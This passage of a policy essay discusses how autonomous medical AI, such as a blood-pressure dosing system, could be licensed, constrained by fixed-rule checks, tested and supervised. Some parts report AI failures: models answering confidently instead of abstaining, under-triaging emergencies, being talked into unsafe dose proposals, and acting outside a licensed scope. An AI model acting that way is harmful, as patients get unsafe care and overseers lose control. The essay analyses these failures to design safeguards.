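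The licence's rules on which patients are eligible could start from the entry criteria for a trial of CURATE.AI, a system that personalises doses. The trial has a target of 45 people aged 30 to 80 with blood pressure of at least 140/90 and good kidney function (an estimated filtration rate above 60), according to its registry entry as reproduced by MedPath. It excludes people whose high blood pressure may result from another disease. The licence could add Cadence's exclusions and admit only people who already take one or two of three medicines.

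| Medicine | Daily doses the system may choose | Blood tests it needs before raising the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | 2.5, 5 or 10 mg | None specific to this drug |
| Losartan | 25, 50 or 100 mg | Potassium and kidney function |
| Chlorthalidone | 12.5 or 25 mg | Sodium, potassium and kidney function |

These come from three of the four first-line drug classes that Frye lists in *From Guidelines to Practice* under the 2025 US guideline. The fourth class, ACE inhibitors, is missing because doctors should not combine those drugs with losartan. A patient might still get an ACE inhibitor from another doctor, so the eligibility check has to screen for one.

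The system may adjust one drug at a time, by one step, until the patient's average home blood pressure falls below 130/80. Protocols differ on how long to wait between steps. Northwestern University's flowchart (2023) calls for reassessment after four weeks, while the University of California's algorithm moves patients to the next step every two weeks, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Four weeks is probably better for a new system, because it leaves time for the last change to take full effect and for a blood test.

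The blood tests must be less than three months old and taken after the last change of dose. The laboratory should supply the results, since patients may not remember which test they had. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the Doctronic pilot, which handles renewals, should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. A system that changes doses seems to need such access.

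The licence should also specify the measuring device, because a system will adjust doses wrongly if the readings are inaccurate, even if its rules are good. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025) advises against relying on cuffless blood pressure devices until they are more precise, although PHTI counts the first such monitor, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, among the advances that could support more capable AI. This licence therefore requires an upper-arm cuff.

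The system must hand the patient over to a clinician if it finds any of the following:

- a reading above 180/120 that persists after a few minutes' rest
- an upper (systolic) average below 100, fainting, or dizziness on standing
- pregnancy or a plan to become pregnant
- potassium outside 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, or a marked fall in kidney function
- a new diagnosis, or a new medicine that may interact, such as lithium or daily ibuprofen
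- readings still above target on the top dose of every prescribed medicine

The guideline summarised by the American Heart Association recommends prompt outpatient treatment with tablets for a blood pressure above 180/120 without acute organ damage, so the reading alone does not make it an emergency. But someone has to check for organ damage, and an app cannot examine the patient. If the patient also reports chest pain, breathlessness or weakness on one side, the app should direct them to emergency services without waiting for a clinician to reply.

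The system must refuse some other requests. It must not start a new medicine, exceed the doses in the table, shorten the wait because a patient is impatient, or advise on a relative's tablets. If someone asks it to treat a urinary infection, it should say that it cannot and tell them where to get help.

### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

The developer can enforce most of these limits with ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, without relying on the AI model. For example, a 58-year-old man might take 5 mg of amlodipine and have home blood pressure readings that average 148/92. Before the conversation starts, one program compares his age, diagnoses, medicines and test results with the eligibility criteria, and treats him as ineligible if a required item is missing.

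The man then answers the model's questions about side effects and other changes. The model records his answers on a form and proposes an action from a short list, such as raising amlodipine by one step. A second program checks the proposal against the dose table and the date of the last change. Only this program can send a prescription. Each stage writes to a log that the model cannot alter. If the man persuades the model to propose 40 mg of amlodipine, the proposal fails because the list contains no such dose.

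Parts of this design are already in use. UpDoc's insulin product computes doses by fixed rules, and Cadence describes "deterministic safety checks" around its own product. Doctronic proposes that its software verify the patient's identity, match the name on a photographed label or pill bottle, and check the prescription network Surescripts for a newer prescription. If the newer one has a different dose or schedule, the case would go to a physician.

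Fixed rules can check only the data they are given, so they will miss a pregnancy that nobody has recorded. They also control orders far better than advice. If a patient has amlodipine at home and the model tells him to take two tablets tonight, a program that checks prescriptions has nothing to block. The developer could restrict dose instructions to sentences written in advance. Screening the rest of the conversation is harder, because a program that can recognise harmful advice would probably be another AI model with its own failings.

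### Limits that depend on the model's judgement

Suppose the same man mentions that he takes ibuprofen every day for his knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys, and because he buys it without a prescription, it probably isn't in any record. The handover rule works only if the model picks up the remark and enters it on the form. If he says he has been getting breathless on the stairs, the model has to recognise that he may have heart failure, which would make him ineligible.

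A nurse practitioner knows where their scope of practice ends and can lose their licence for exceeding it. An AI model has no career to lose, so a penalty can only work through the company responsible for it. A general model has also learned a great deal about both heart failure and knee pain, so it can answer fluently about either, even if its licence covers only one.

Doctronic's proposal relies on this kind of judgement too. The software refers a case to a physician when it detects conflicting information, when the case is too complex, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. A simple program can spot two conflicting doses, but suspecting a complication requires interpreting the patient's account. Doctronic also has a language model review every interaction. This review may catch some errors, but it could miss the same things the first model missed.

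Studies of whether models decline questions they cannot answer have been fairly discouraging, although newer models have since replaced many of those tested. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models multiple-choice medical questions, some of which had no correct option. The models consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and answered confidently even when the right answer was missing. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that included some with no answer and some with false premises. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Carefully written instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

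*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's consumer health service escalates cases, using 60 written cases with varied details. In 52% of the cases that physicians considered emergencies, the service recommended something less urgent than emergency care. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Written cases are an imperfect guide to real conversations, but a blood-pressure licence could hardly rely on the model alone to spot an emergency.

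These studies mostly test whether a model declines or escalates when it does not know enough or the case is too dangerous. A licence also requires it to decline cases outside its scope, even when it knows the answer. The model may choose the right antibiotic for the urinary infection and still exceed its licence, so greater medical knowledge won't necessarily make it better at staying within scope.

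A regulator could test whether the system hands patients over to a clinician when it should. Before signing an agreement, Utah already asks applicants for a working demonstration that officials can try to break, along with the company's own test cases if the product uses generative AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The test should count needless handovers as well as missed ones. Suppose 10,000 patients use the system each month and 200 of them have a problem that only the conversation reveals. If the system catches 95% of those, it misses 10 people. If it also hands over 10% of the other 9,800, clinicians receive 1,170 cases, of which 980 did not need them. A more cautious setting would miss fewer people but lead to more needless handovers.

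Nobody has settled what miss rate is acceptable. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, similarly asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knew.

### Where the law draws the lines now

Slides from the State of Utah list "No framework for competency, scope, or oversight" among the gaps in regulation. On 24 November 2026, the state's AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the 2027 legislative session that would fill part of that gap. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office says it is "not set in stone".

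Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the three classes of AI system in Utah's draft rules. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and can act on a patient before any provider has checked the decision. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a clinician's check of the specific output before it reaches the patient. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement.

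The same blood-pressure software could fall into any of these classes, depending on how a clinic used it.

| How the clinic uses the software | Utah's draft | PHTI | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests a dose and a clinician decides | Assistive | Level 2 | Advisory; no licence needed |
| It changes doses under a protocol and a clinician can intervene | Directive; sandbox only | Level 3 | Supervised autonomous; licence needed |
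| It prescribes and changes doses by itself | Integrated autonomous; sandbox only | Level 4 | Fully autonomous; licence needed |

The line between advice and action is easy to blur. The Cicero Institute's definition of advisory AI includes suggestions made directly to patients, and its act exempts such software when the condition is chronic and non-critical. A company could therefore argue that an app which suggests 10 mg of amlodipine to someone with a bottle at home needs no licence, because the patient makes the decision. The earlier bill from the Iowa Legislature was slightly stricter. Under that bill, the user was expected to review each suggestion, put it in context and decide whether to act on it at every encounter. Under the August act, the user is only expected to determine how to proceed.

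Utah's draft would also require a hospital to state in writing, for every AI tool, which version the hospital runs, which class the tool belongs to, which patients it serves and who may act on its output. The hospital would have to name who is told of a failure and who is legally responsible. These answers would amount to a local scope of practice, which the state would enforce through the hospital's licence. An app that no hospital runs isn't covered by such a licence, so its limits would have to come from the sandbox agreement.

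Other states reserve particular tasks for people. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional must also approve any treatment plan that AI generates. New York requires a clinical reviewer to make any adverse decision when an insurer judges whether care is necessary. The New York law does not mention AI, but the *State AI Health Tracker* concludes that an insurer cannot rely on AI alone to refuse care.

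California came close to adopting a list like Illinois's. Its SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to review and approve any AI work in psychotherapy that involved therapeutic decisions or conversation, assessments, treatment plans, emotion detection, triage or screening. The bill made narrow exceptions. As Nonalgorithmic explains, software could have scored a standard questionnaire and sent the result to a professional, but could not have judged what the score meant for the patient. Software could have talked to patients by itself if the FDA had authorised it for that use and it met federal privacy rules. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools.

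Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on 30 September 2026, objecting that its restrictions, such as requiring direct approval of routine screening results, were too broad. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protecting clinicians who overrule decision-support software, because it would have left the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. But he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to a licensed professional. Changing the dose of a prescription medicine is normally one of those functions, so the system in the example would probably need a clinician's decision in California, however well it performed in tests.

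California also restricts titles. Since January 2026, under AB 489, companies may not use terms or design features that falsely imply that a licensed professional is providing an AI system's advice. A rule on titles does not limit the advice itself, and it could be hard to reconcile with a licence for software. The Cicero Institute's act would require an autonomous system to tell patients that it is an "Autonomous AI Provider licensed by [State]". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, by contrast wants disclosures to call AI a software tool and avoid any language implying professional licensure.

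### Do narrow licences waste a general model?

The man with high blood pressure also has a bad knee and perhaps early heart failure. A general model can discuss all three problems, but under the example licence it must pass two of them to a clinician. If his county has no clinician, he may get no care for those two. Participants in the PHTI workshop said that it is safest to start with people who have simple conditions, but that people with complex illness or little access to care stand to gain the most. They disagreed about which group should come first.

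A narrow task can still be valuable. The University of California built its five-step blood pressure algorithm into the records of six medical centres, where clinicians used it. Among 90,000 patients, the share with controlled blood pressure rose from 68.5% to nearly 74% over two years, according to Fernandez, writing for the university. That is roughly 5,000 more patients, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the algorithm caused the whole improvement. The algorithm did not need a general model. A system that applied similar steps between appointments might do more good than one with a wider scope and less reliable judgement.

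The usual reply to the objection is that the scope can grow. Always On Call's *Bottom of License*, an essay on medical AI, proposes starting with tasks that barely need a professional, such as refills and simple dose changes, and using the experience to inform riskier ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) disputes that even renewals belong in this category, because the prescriber may need to notice an overdue blood test, a side effect or a new interaction. The disagreement narrows if the licence lets the system act only when those checks are complete, but remains wide if the model itself has to decide whether anything is wrong.

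The state might next allow the example system to add a second medicine, then let it treat people with reduced kidney function, and later those with diabetes. PHTI describes a way to avoid repeating the full review each time. A regulator would define a principle such as "safe medication adjustment" and test a company's dosing logic against it once. Later products that used the same logic would only have to show that they conformed, and the company could update the underlying model without a full new application. This is reasonable for fixed dosing rules, which behave the same way in every product, but much less convincing for the conversation with the patient, because a new model may miss the remark about ibuprofen that the old one caught.

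Widening a licence task by task also creates combinations that nobody has tested. A system might be safe at adjusting the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone and, under a second permission, the diabetes drug empagliflozin. Both drugs make the body lose fluid, so two dose changes that are each acceptable alone could together leave an older patient dehydrated and faint. Each extension would need tests on patients whose treatment also falls under the earlier permissions.

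The state must also be able to withdraw permission for a task. Under the Cicero Institute's act, a company can apply to move from supervised to autonomous operation once its data match or exceed human benchmarks. But a new general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do requires a two-thirds vote of the advisory board and written findings that the rule is the least restrictive way to address a proven safety risk. The official could still discipline a single company, but would find it much harder to act on a problem common to every blood-pressure system.

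## What should an AI system have to prove before it treats patients?

Bergman and colleagues would have a clinical AI system start with the US Medical Licensing Examination, as doctors do. Bergman told Penn LDI that the system would need to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps and on any relevant specialty board examination. Human candidates only have to pass, so on paper the standard would be higher for software. Applying the rule would also require the examiners' help, because since 2022 they have reported only a pass or fail on the first step.

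Even so, the bar is probably too low. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models now score nearly perfectly on licensing examinations. If every serious applicant does that well, a regulator can't use the score to choose between them. Bressman writes that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark".

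### Why a score means less for a model than for a person

A medical student who can answer a question about heart failure has usually spent months on hospital wards and seen patients with the condition. Students tend to develop knowledge and practical skill together, and if they don't, a supervisor has plenty of time to notice during residency.

A model can acquire medical knowledge without clinical skill. It may choose the right drug for heart failure on paper but fail to ask a breathless man how many pillows he sleeps on. The examination would not reveal this, because its questions already include the relevant facts about the patient and leave out most of the irrelevant ones. The model may also have been trained on published questions or similar ones, so a correct answer could reflect memory more than reasoning.

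A gap in a model's knowledge also puts more patients at risk than the same gap in one doctor's knowledge, because the model repeats the error in every clinic that uses it.

The examination is still useful, because it costs almost nothing to run and a system that fails it should go no further. But a regulator can learn little from a pass about how the system will behave when it has to gather the information itself.

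### Simulated cases

Simulated cases test some of that. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Nori, Daswani and colleagues had described the method in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. In each one, the doctor or AI system sees two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

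A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what the player requests. If the player orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model then scores the diagnosis from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the true diagnosis.

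MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another objects to wasteful tests. In one example from the preprint, a patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

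In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

That is a very large lead, but it's hard to use as evidence for a licence. The physicians worked alone, and those in the preprint were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They also typed their questions to a computer and never saw a patient. A score of 47% on fairly typical emergencies suggests that the simulation lacks something doctors rely on in practice, although it may also mean that doctors miss more than people think.

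Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the patients in the difficult cases was healthy or had a minor illness, so the cases could not show how often the system raises a false alarm. Software that suspected a rare disease in everybody might do well on them but cause many needless scans and biopsies in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases are closer to routine work, but they too end at the diagnosis, before treatment.

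A system that gets the final diagnosis right may also be weak at an earlier stage. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found leading models accurate on final diagnoses but poorer at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. A system that decides who needs to see a doctor today depends on that list, because it has to account for a dangerous condition before anyone has confirmed it.

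The most useful simulated patients for the blood-pressure licence would be ordinary ones. Many would have nothing new wrong with them, some would forget which tablets they had taken, and a few would mention daily ibuprofen in the middle of a story about their knee. The regulator could include as many of the ibuprofen cases as it wanted, which it can never do with real patients.

### What happens when the public uses the software

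Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested language models with real people rather than simulated patients, which answer clearly and do as they are told. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek care, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

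When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the course of action about as well as those with one, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

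Some of the loss came from users leaving out important information. They did so in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the investigators read closely, and in nine of those they never supplied more. The models' answers also contributed. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but they offered an average of 2.2 possibilities each time, only about a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking the right one.

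Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. They gave the models 236 examination questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. They then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the people had, and their results were only weakly related to the people's.

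The trial has two obvious weaknesses. Nobody in it was ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or more frantically, than someone reading about one. The models are also old, and a newer one might ask the follow-up questions these missed. A product built for patients could be designed to always ask them.

Newer models seem to do better in tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a re-run of the 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues used to test ChatGPT Health, which had recommended too little urgency for about half the emergencies. Six recent models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time on the original prompts. But wording and layout still affected the results. Claude Opus's score fell by 9.2 percentage points when the cases were presented as free text, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Every model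 also did worse on cases that gave only symptoms than on those with measurements or test results. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 65.8% on the symptom-only cases and 82.5% on the others.

A person at home usually has only symptoms. Doctors train for years to extract a diagnosis from an incomplete and disorderly account, as Ranji points out in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji* (2026), a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco. Models do best on tidy case summaries, which doctors use that skill to write.

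Before letting real patients use a system, a regulator could reasonably ask for a trial like the Oxford one, using the current version of the product and people who resemble its future users. Such a trial is quick, and bad advice does participants no harm because their illnesses are imaginary.

Studies with real patients have begun. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that took histories from people with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Clinical staff supervised in real time and never had to stop a conversation for safety. Patients and clinicians responded well. The investigators describe the study as an initial test of feasibility and call for larger comparative studies. It shows that the conversations can go smoothly under close supervision in one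 practice, but a licence to work unsupervised would require more evidence.

### How many supervised cases are enough?

The next stage is supervised deployment. In Utah's renewal pilot, for instance, a practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026, according to Tanner. Bergman doesn't say how many cases clinicians should review before the system gets its licence, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea.

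Suppose the system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that reviewers see no serious error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still give at least a 5% chance of a clean record, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

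| Reviewed cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Monthly errors at that rate, with 10,000 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But after 500 cases without a serious error, a regulator still cannot statistically rule out 60 serious errors a month in a service of that size. A shorter trial provides even weaker evidence. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of completing 100 cases without one.

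*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies in one part of its test. The 95% interval for that success rate still extends down to 87.7%, so the data can't exclude a miss rate of about 12%. The model also chose the right level of urgency in only 43% of all 112 cases, and on average it overestimated urgency, which makes it easier to catch every emergency.

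Requiring a perfect record can fail a system that is safe enough. A system whose true rate is one serious error in 20,000 cases is twice as safe as a limit of one in 10,000 requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. A sensible rule would therefore allow some errors. If the system makes one, the regulator needs about 47,000 cases to show that its rate is below one in 10,000. At five minutes per case, the reviews would take a clinician about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

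The upper bound is higher for smaller groups of patients. If 5% of the 500 people in a trial are over 80, the bound for those 25 people is about 11% even if nothing goes wrong. To get it down to 0.6%, the company would have to recruit 500 people over 80, which means 10,000 patients overall at the same proportion. A system could therefore look safe on average but have a serious problem in people with poor kidney function or people who speak little English.

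Some dangers may not come up in a trial at all. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is pregnant without the system's records showing it. A trial of 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no such patient. By the same rule of three, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one case would be little evidence of how the system handles the rest.

Simulated cases can replace some real ones. If the dangerous situation arises in one patient in 1,000, and the system misses it at most one time in ten, the rate of harm is at most one in 10,000. Thirty simulated cases without a miss are enough to put a 10% upper bound on the miss rate, so 30 well-made cases could replace most of the 30,000 real ones otherwise needed for that danger. However, Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones, and only live cases can reveal dangers that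 nobody has thought to simulate.

All of these numbers are optimistic. They are correct only if reviewers notice every serious error, and if reviewers notice only half, the upper bound doubles. A missed cancer, for example, may not be discovered until long after the review. The regulator also learns less from ten dose changes for one patient than from one change for each of ten patients, because the same overlooked fact may affect all ten of the one patient's changes. If the company replaces the base model halfway through, the cases from before the change may provide little evidence about the new version.

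Requiring 30,000 clean cases would hold an AI system to a stricter standard than a new doctor. No residency could provide that many cases, and a doctor who made one serious error in 10,000 decisions would be remarkably good. But the state has long experience of how people with that training behave, including how they fail. It has almost none with a given piece of software, which may also make more decisions in a month than a doctor makes in a year. Still, the difficulty of collecting so many cases shows why a supervised period can't provide all the evidence. The state could instead grant independence in steps, with a cap on patient numbers that rises as the clean cases accumulate. If the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.6%, a cap of 500 patients limits the expected number of serious errors to three.

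### Good results in one hospital may not carry over to another

Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as the reason. Epic supplies electronic records to many American hospitals. Its model, an older kind of AI that calculates a risk score, scanned hospital patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test of it.

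Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan carried out that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They applied the model to 38,455 stays in their own hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. A common measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

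At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The patients it could have helped most were those whom clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time, and it identified just 183 of them, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

The discrepancy with Epic's figures may partly reflect different definitions of sepsis. Epic's figures came from different patients, records and habits of care, and the hospitals that bought the model had no easy way to know that those figures would not hold for them. The episode doesn't show how well a modern language model would do.

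A hospital can check this before anyone relies on the software by running it silently on current patients, with its recommendations hidden, and comparing them with what the clinicians did and what happened next. The rule of three again limits what small clinics can detect. A rural clinic with 40 suitable patients a month would take more than a year to collect 500 cases. It could still detect a gross failure, such as a laboratory that reports potassium in a unit the software misreads, but it would have to rely on pooled results from similar clinics for anything rarer. For an app sold directly to patients, the regulator would have to specify which groups of users the company should check separately.

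### Do patients do better?

Accuracy matters because it should lead to better health, but often it doesn't. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) report the conclusions of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. They write that most standards for responsible medical AI concern safety monitoring or whether institutions follow the right procedures, and few concern whether patients' health improves. They add that a tool's effect depends heavily on its interface, its users' training and the place where they use it. A trial that measures patients' health therefore tests the tool and these conditions together.

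For a narrow task, such a trial can be small. In a 2023 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford compared a voice app that adjusted insulin doses with usual care in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes. The typical app user reached a suitable dose in 15 days, while more than half of the usual-care group had not reached one when the trial ended after eight weeks. But with only 16 people using the app, the trial was too small to show much about safety. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would have been about 17%.

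A larger trial might aim to show that if the system's patients do worse than clinicians' patients, the difference is within an agreed margin. Suppose that 70% of people under a clinician's care reach their blood pressure target, and the regulator would accept no less than 65% for the AI system. With the usual statistical settings, the trial would need about 1,300 patients in each group. A company that wants to treat hundreds of thousands of people could easily afford a trial of that size.

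If 1% of patients have a stroke each year, a trial would need nearly 40,000 patients in each group to rule out a rise to 1.2%. For a system that treats high blood pressure, the regulator could accept controlled blood pressure as a substitute for counting strokes, because decades of drug trials have established that lowering blood pressure prevents them. It could count falls, fainting and kidney injuries separately. A system that diagnoses new symptoms has no such substitute, so its trial would have to follow patients, including those the system had reassured, for long enough to learn what was wrong with them.

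Many companies would probably resist trials on this scale, since hardly any of the AI devices in Lunde's search had a study of patient outcomes. But most of those devices pass their results to a clinician. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger when the software's decision goes straight to the patient.

### Which doctor, or which care, to compare with

All these comparisons need a human standard, and the choice of standard can decide the result. The median doctor is the most natural choice, and Bergman uses a version of it for the examination. This standard is demanding, because half of all doctors fall below the median and most of them keep their licences. But it is also lax, because a system can beat the median on average and still make errors that hardly any doctor would make.

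One AI system might make errors in 2% of cases, all of them close calls on which good doctors disagree. Another might err in only 1%, but in half of those errors it tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to lie down in a dark room. The second system has the better average, but a court would judge it more harshly under malpractice law, because the standard is what a reasonably prudent clinician would have done in the particular case, and no prudent clinician would have given that advice. A regulator could use both tests, with one limit on the average error rate and a separate, much stricter limit on errors that a panel of clinicians considers inexcusable.

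A third possibility is to compare the system with the care its patients would otherwise get. If the patients of Bergman's rural clinic now wait weeks, drive for hours or give up, a system somewhat worse than the median doctor may still do them a lot of good, and a regulator that keeps it out will cause harm that no statistics record. The Cicero Institute worries that regulators will set high standards to shield practitioners from competition, and its act includes a legislative finding that rules must not serve to protect the economic interests of human practitioners.

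The alternative to a licensed AI system is seldom nothing, but it is hard to know what it is. People search the internet, ask a pharmacist or wait to see whether they get better. In the Oxford trial, people without a language model did at least as well as those who had one. About one American adult in six already consults a chatbot about health every month, so the alternative to a licensed system may well be an unlicensed one. That could be an argument for licensing a system that is merely decent, but it is also a reason to measure what people in a given county do before assuming that any software would be an improvement.

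The comparison also goes out of date. If a clinic hires a nurse practitioner or starts offering video appointments, a system that was better than nothing is then worse than the care patients could otherwise have. By then, insurers might prefer the system because it is cheap. Robert Wachter, one of Bergman's co-authors, has predicted that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", with the best care coming from physicians who use AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* article that the investment firm Khosla Ventures has posted on its website, disputes the prediction. If Wachter is right, a low benchmark adopted for patients without a doctor could lower the standard of care for patients who have one.

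Limiting the scope of the licence would partly remedy this. A system that has matched good clinicians in a proper trial could be licensed to work anywhere. One that has only been shown to beat the available alternative should be licensed only where patients still have nothing but that alternative, and the state would need to check at each renewal whether a clinician had become available.

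## Does review by a clinician make an AI system safer?

Most licensing proposals would start an AI system under supervision, as a hospital starts a new resident. The Cicero Institute, in promoting its act, argues that nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained independence in the same way. The supervisor would stop mistakes before they reach patients, and the record of those reviews would later justify giving the system more independence. Both the protection and the record depend on a supervisor who notices when the system is wrong and doesn't override it when it is right.

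### The case for removing the reviewer

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that review by clinicians will soon make care worse. They say generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a patient's history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than clinicians alone, they argue, clinicians who correct it will make it perform worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

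In an interview with Southwick (2026), published as *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel explained that doctors who correct a system that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but changes a fraction *f* of its correct decisions to wrong ones. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review lowers it only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The table assumes a reviewer who corrects half the errors and changes 1% of the correct decisions to wrong ones.

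| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

This reviewer adds more errors than they catch when the system's error rate is below about 2%. But the calculation counts all errors equally. If a clinician wrongly blocks a renewal, the patient may only have to make a phone call, while an error the clinician catches might have damaged a kidney. Even in the bottom row, review does more good than harm if a caught error matters more than 20 times as much as an added one. A regulator could also reduce the added errors by letting the reviewer hold a decision for a second opinion but not replace it alone.

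It is harder to show that AI alone is better with patients. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the four authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that AI's superiority "remains unproven", Southwick reports. Two of the authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. That doesn't make the argument wrong. The physician Vinay Prasad describes a fierce response from doctors online, but he considers the argument's central claim entirely possible.

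Emanuel, with Bergman and Wachter, also wrote the licensing proposal, under which clinicians would review a new system's cases. The two positions are compatible if the review is a test that ends once the system has passed.

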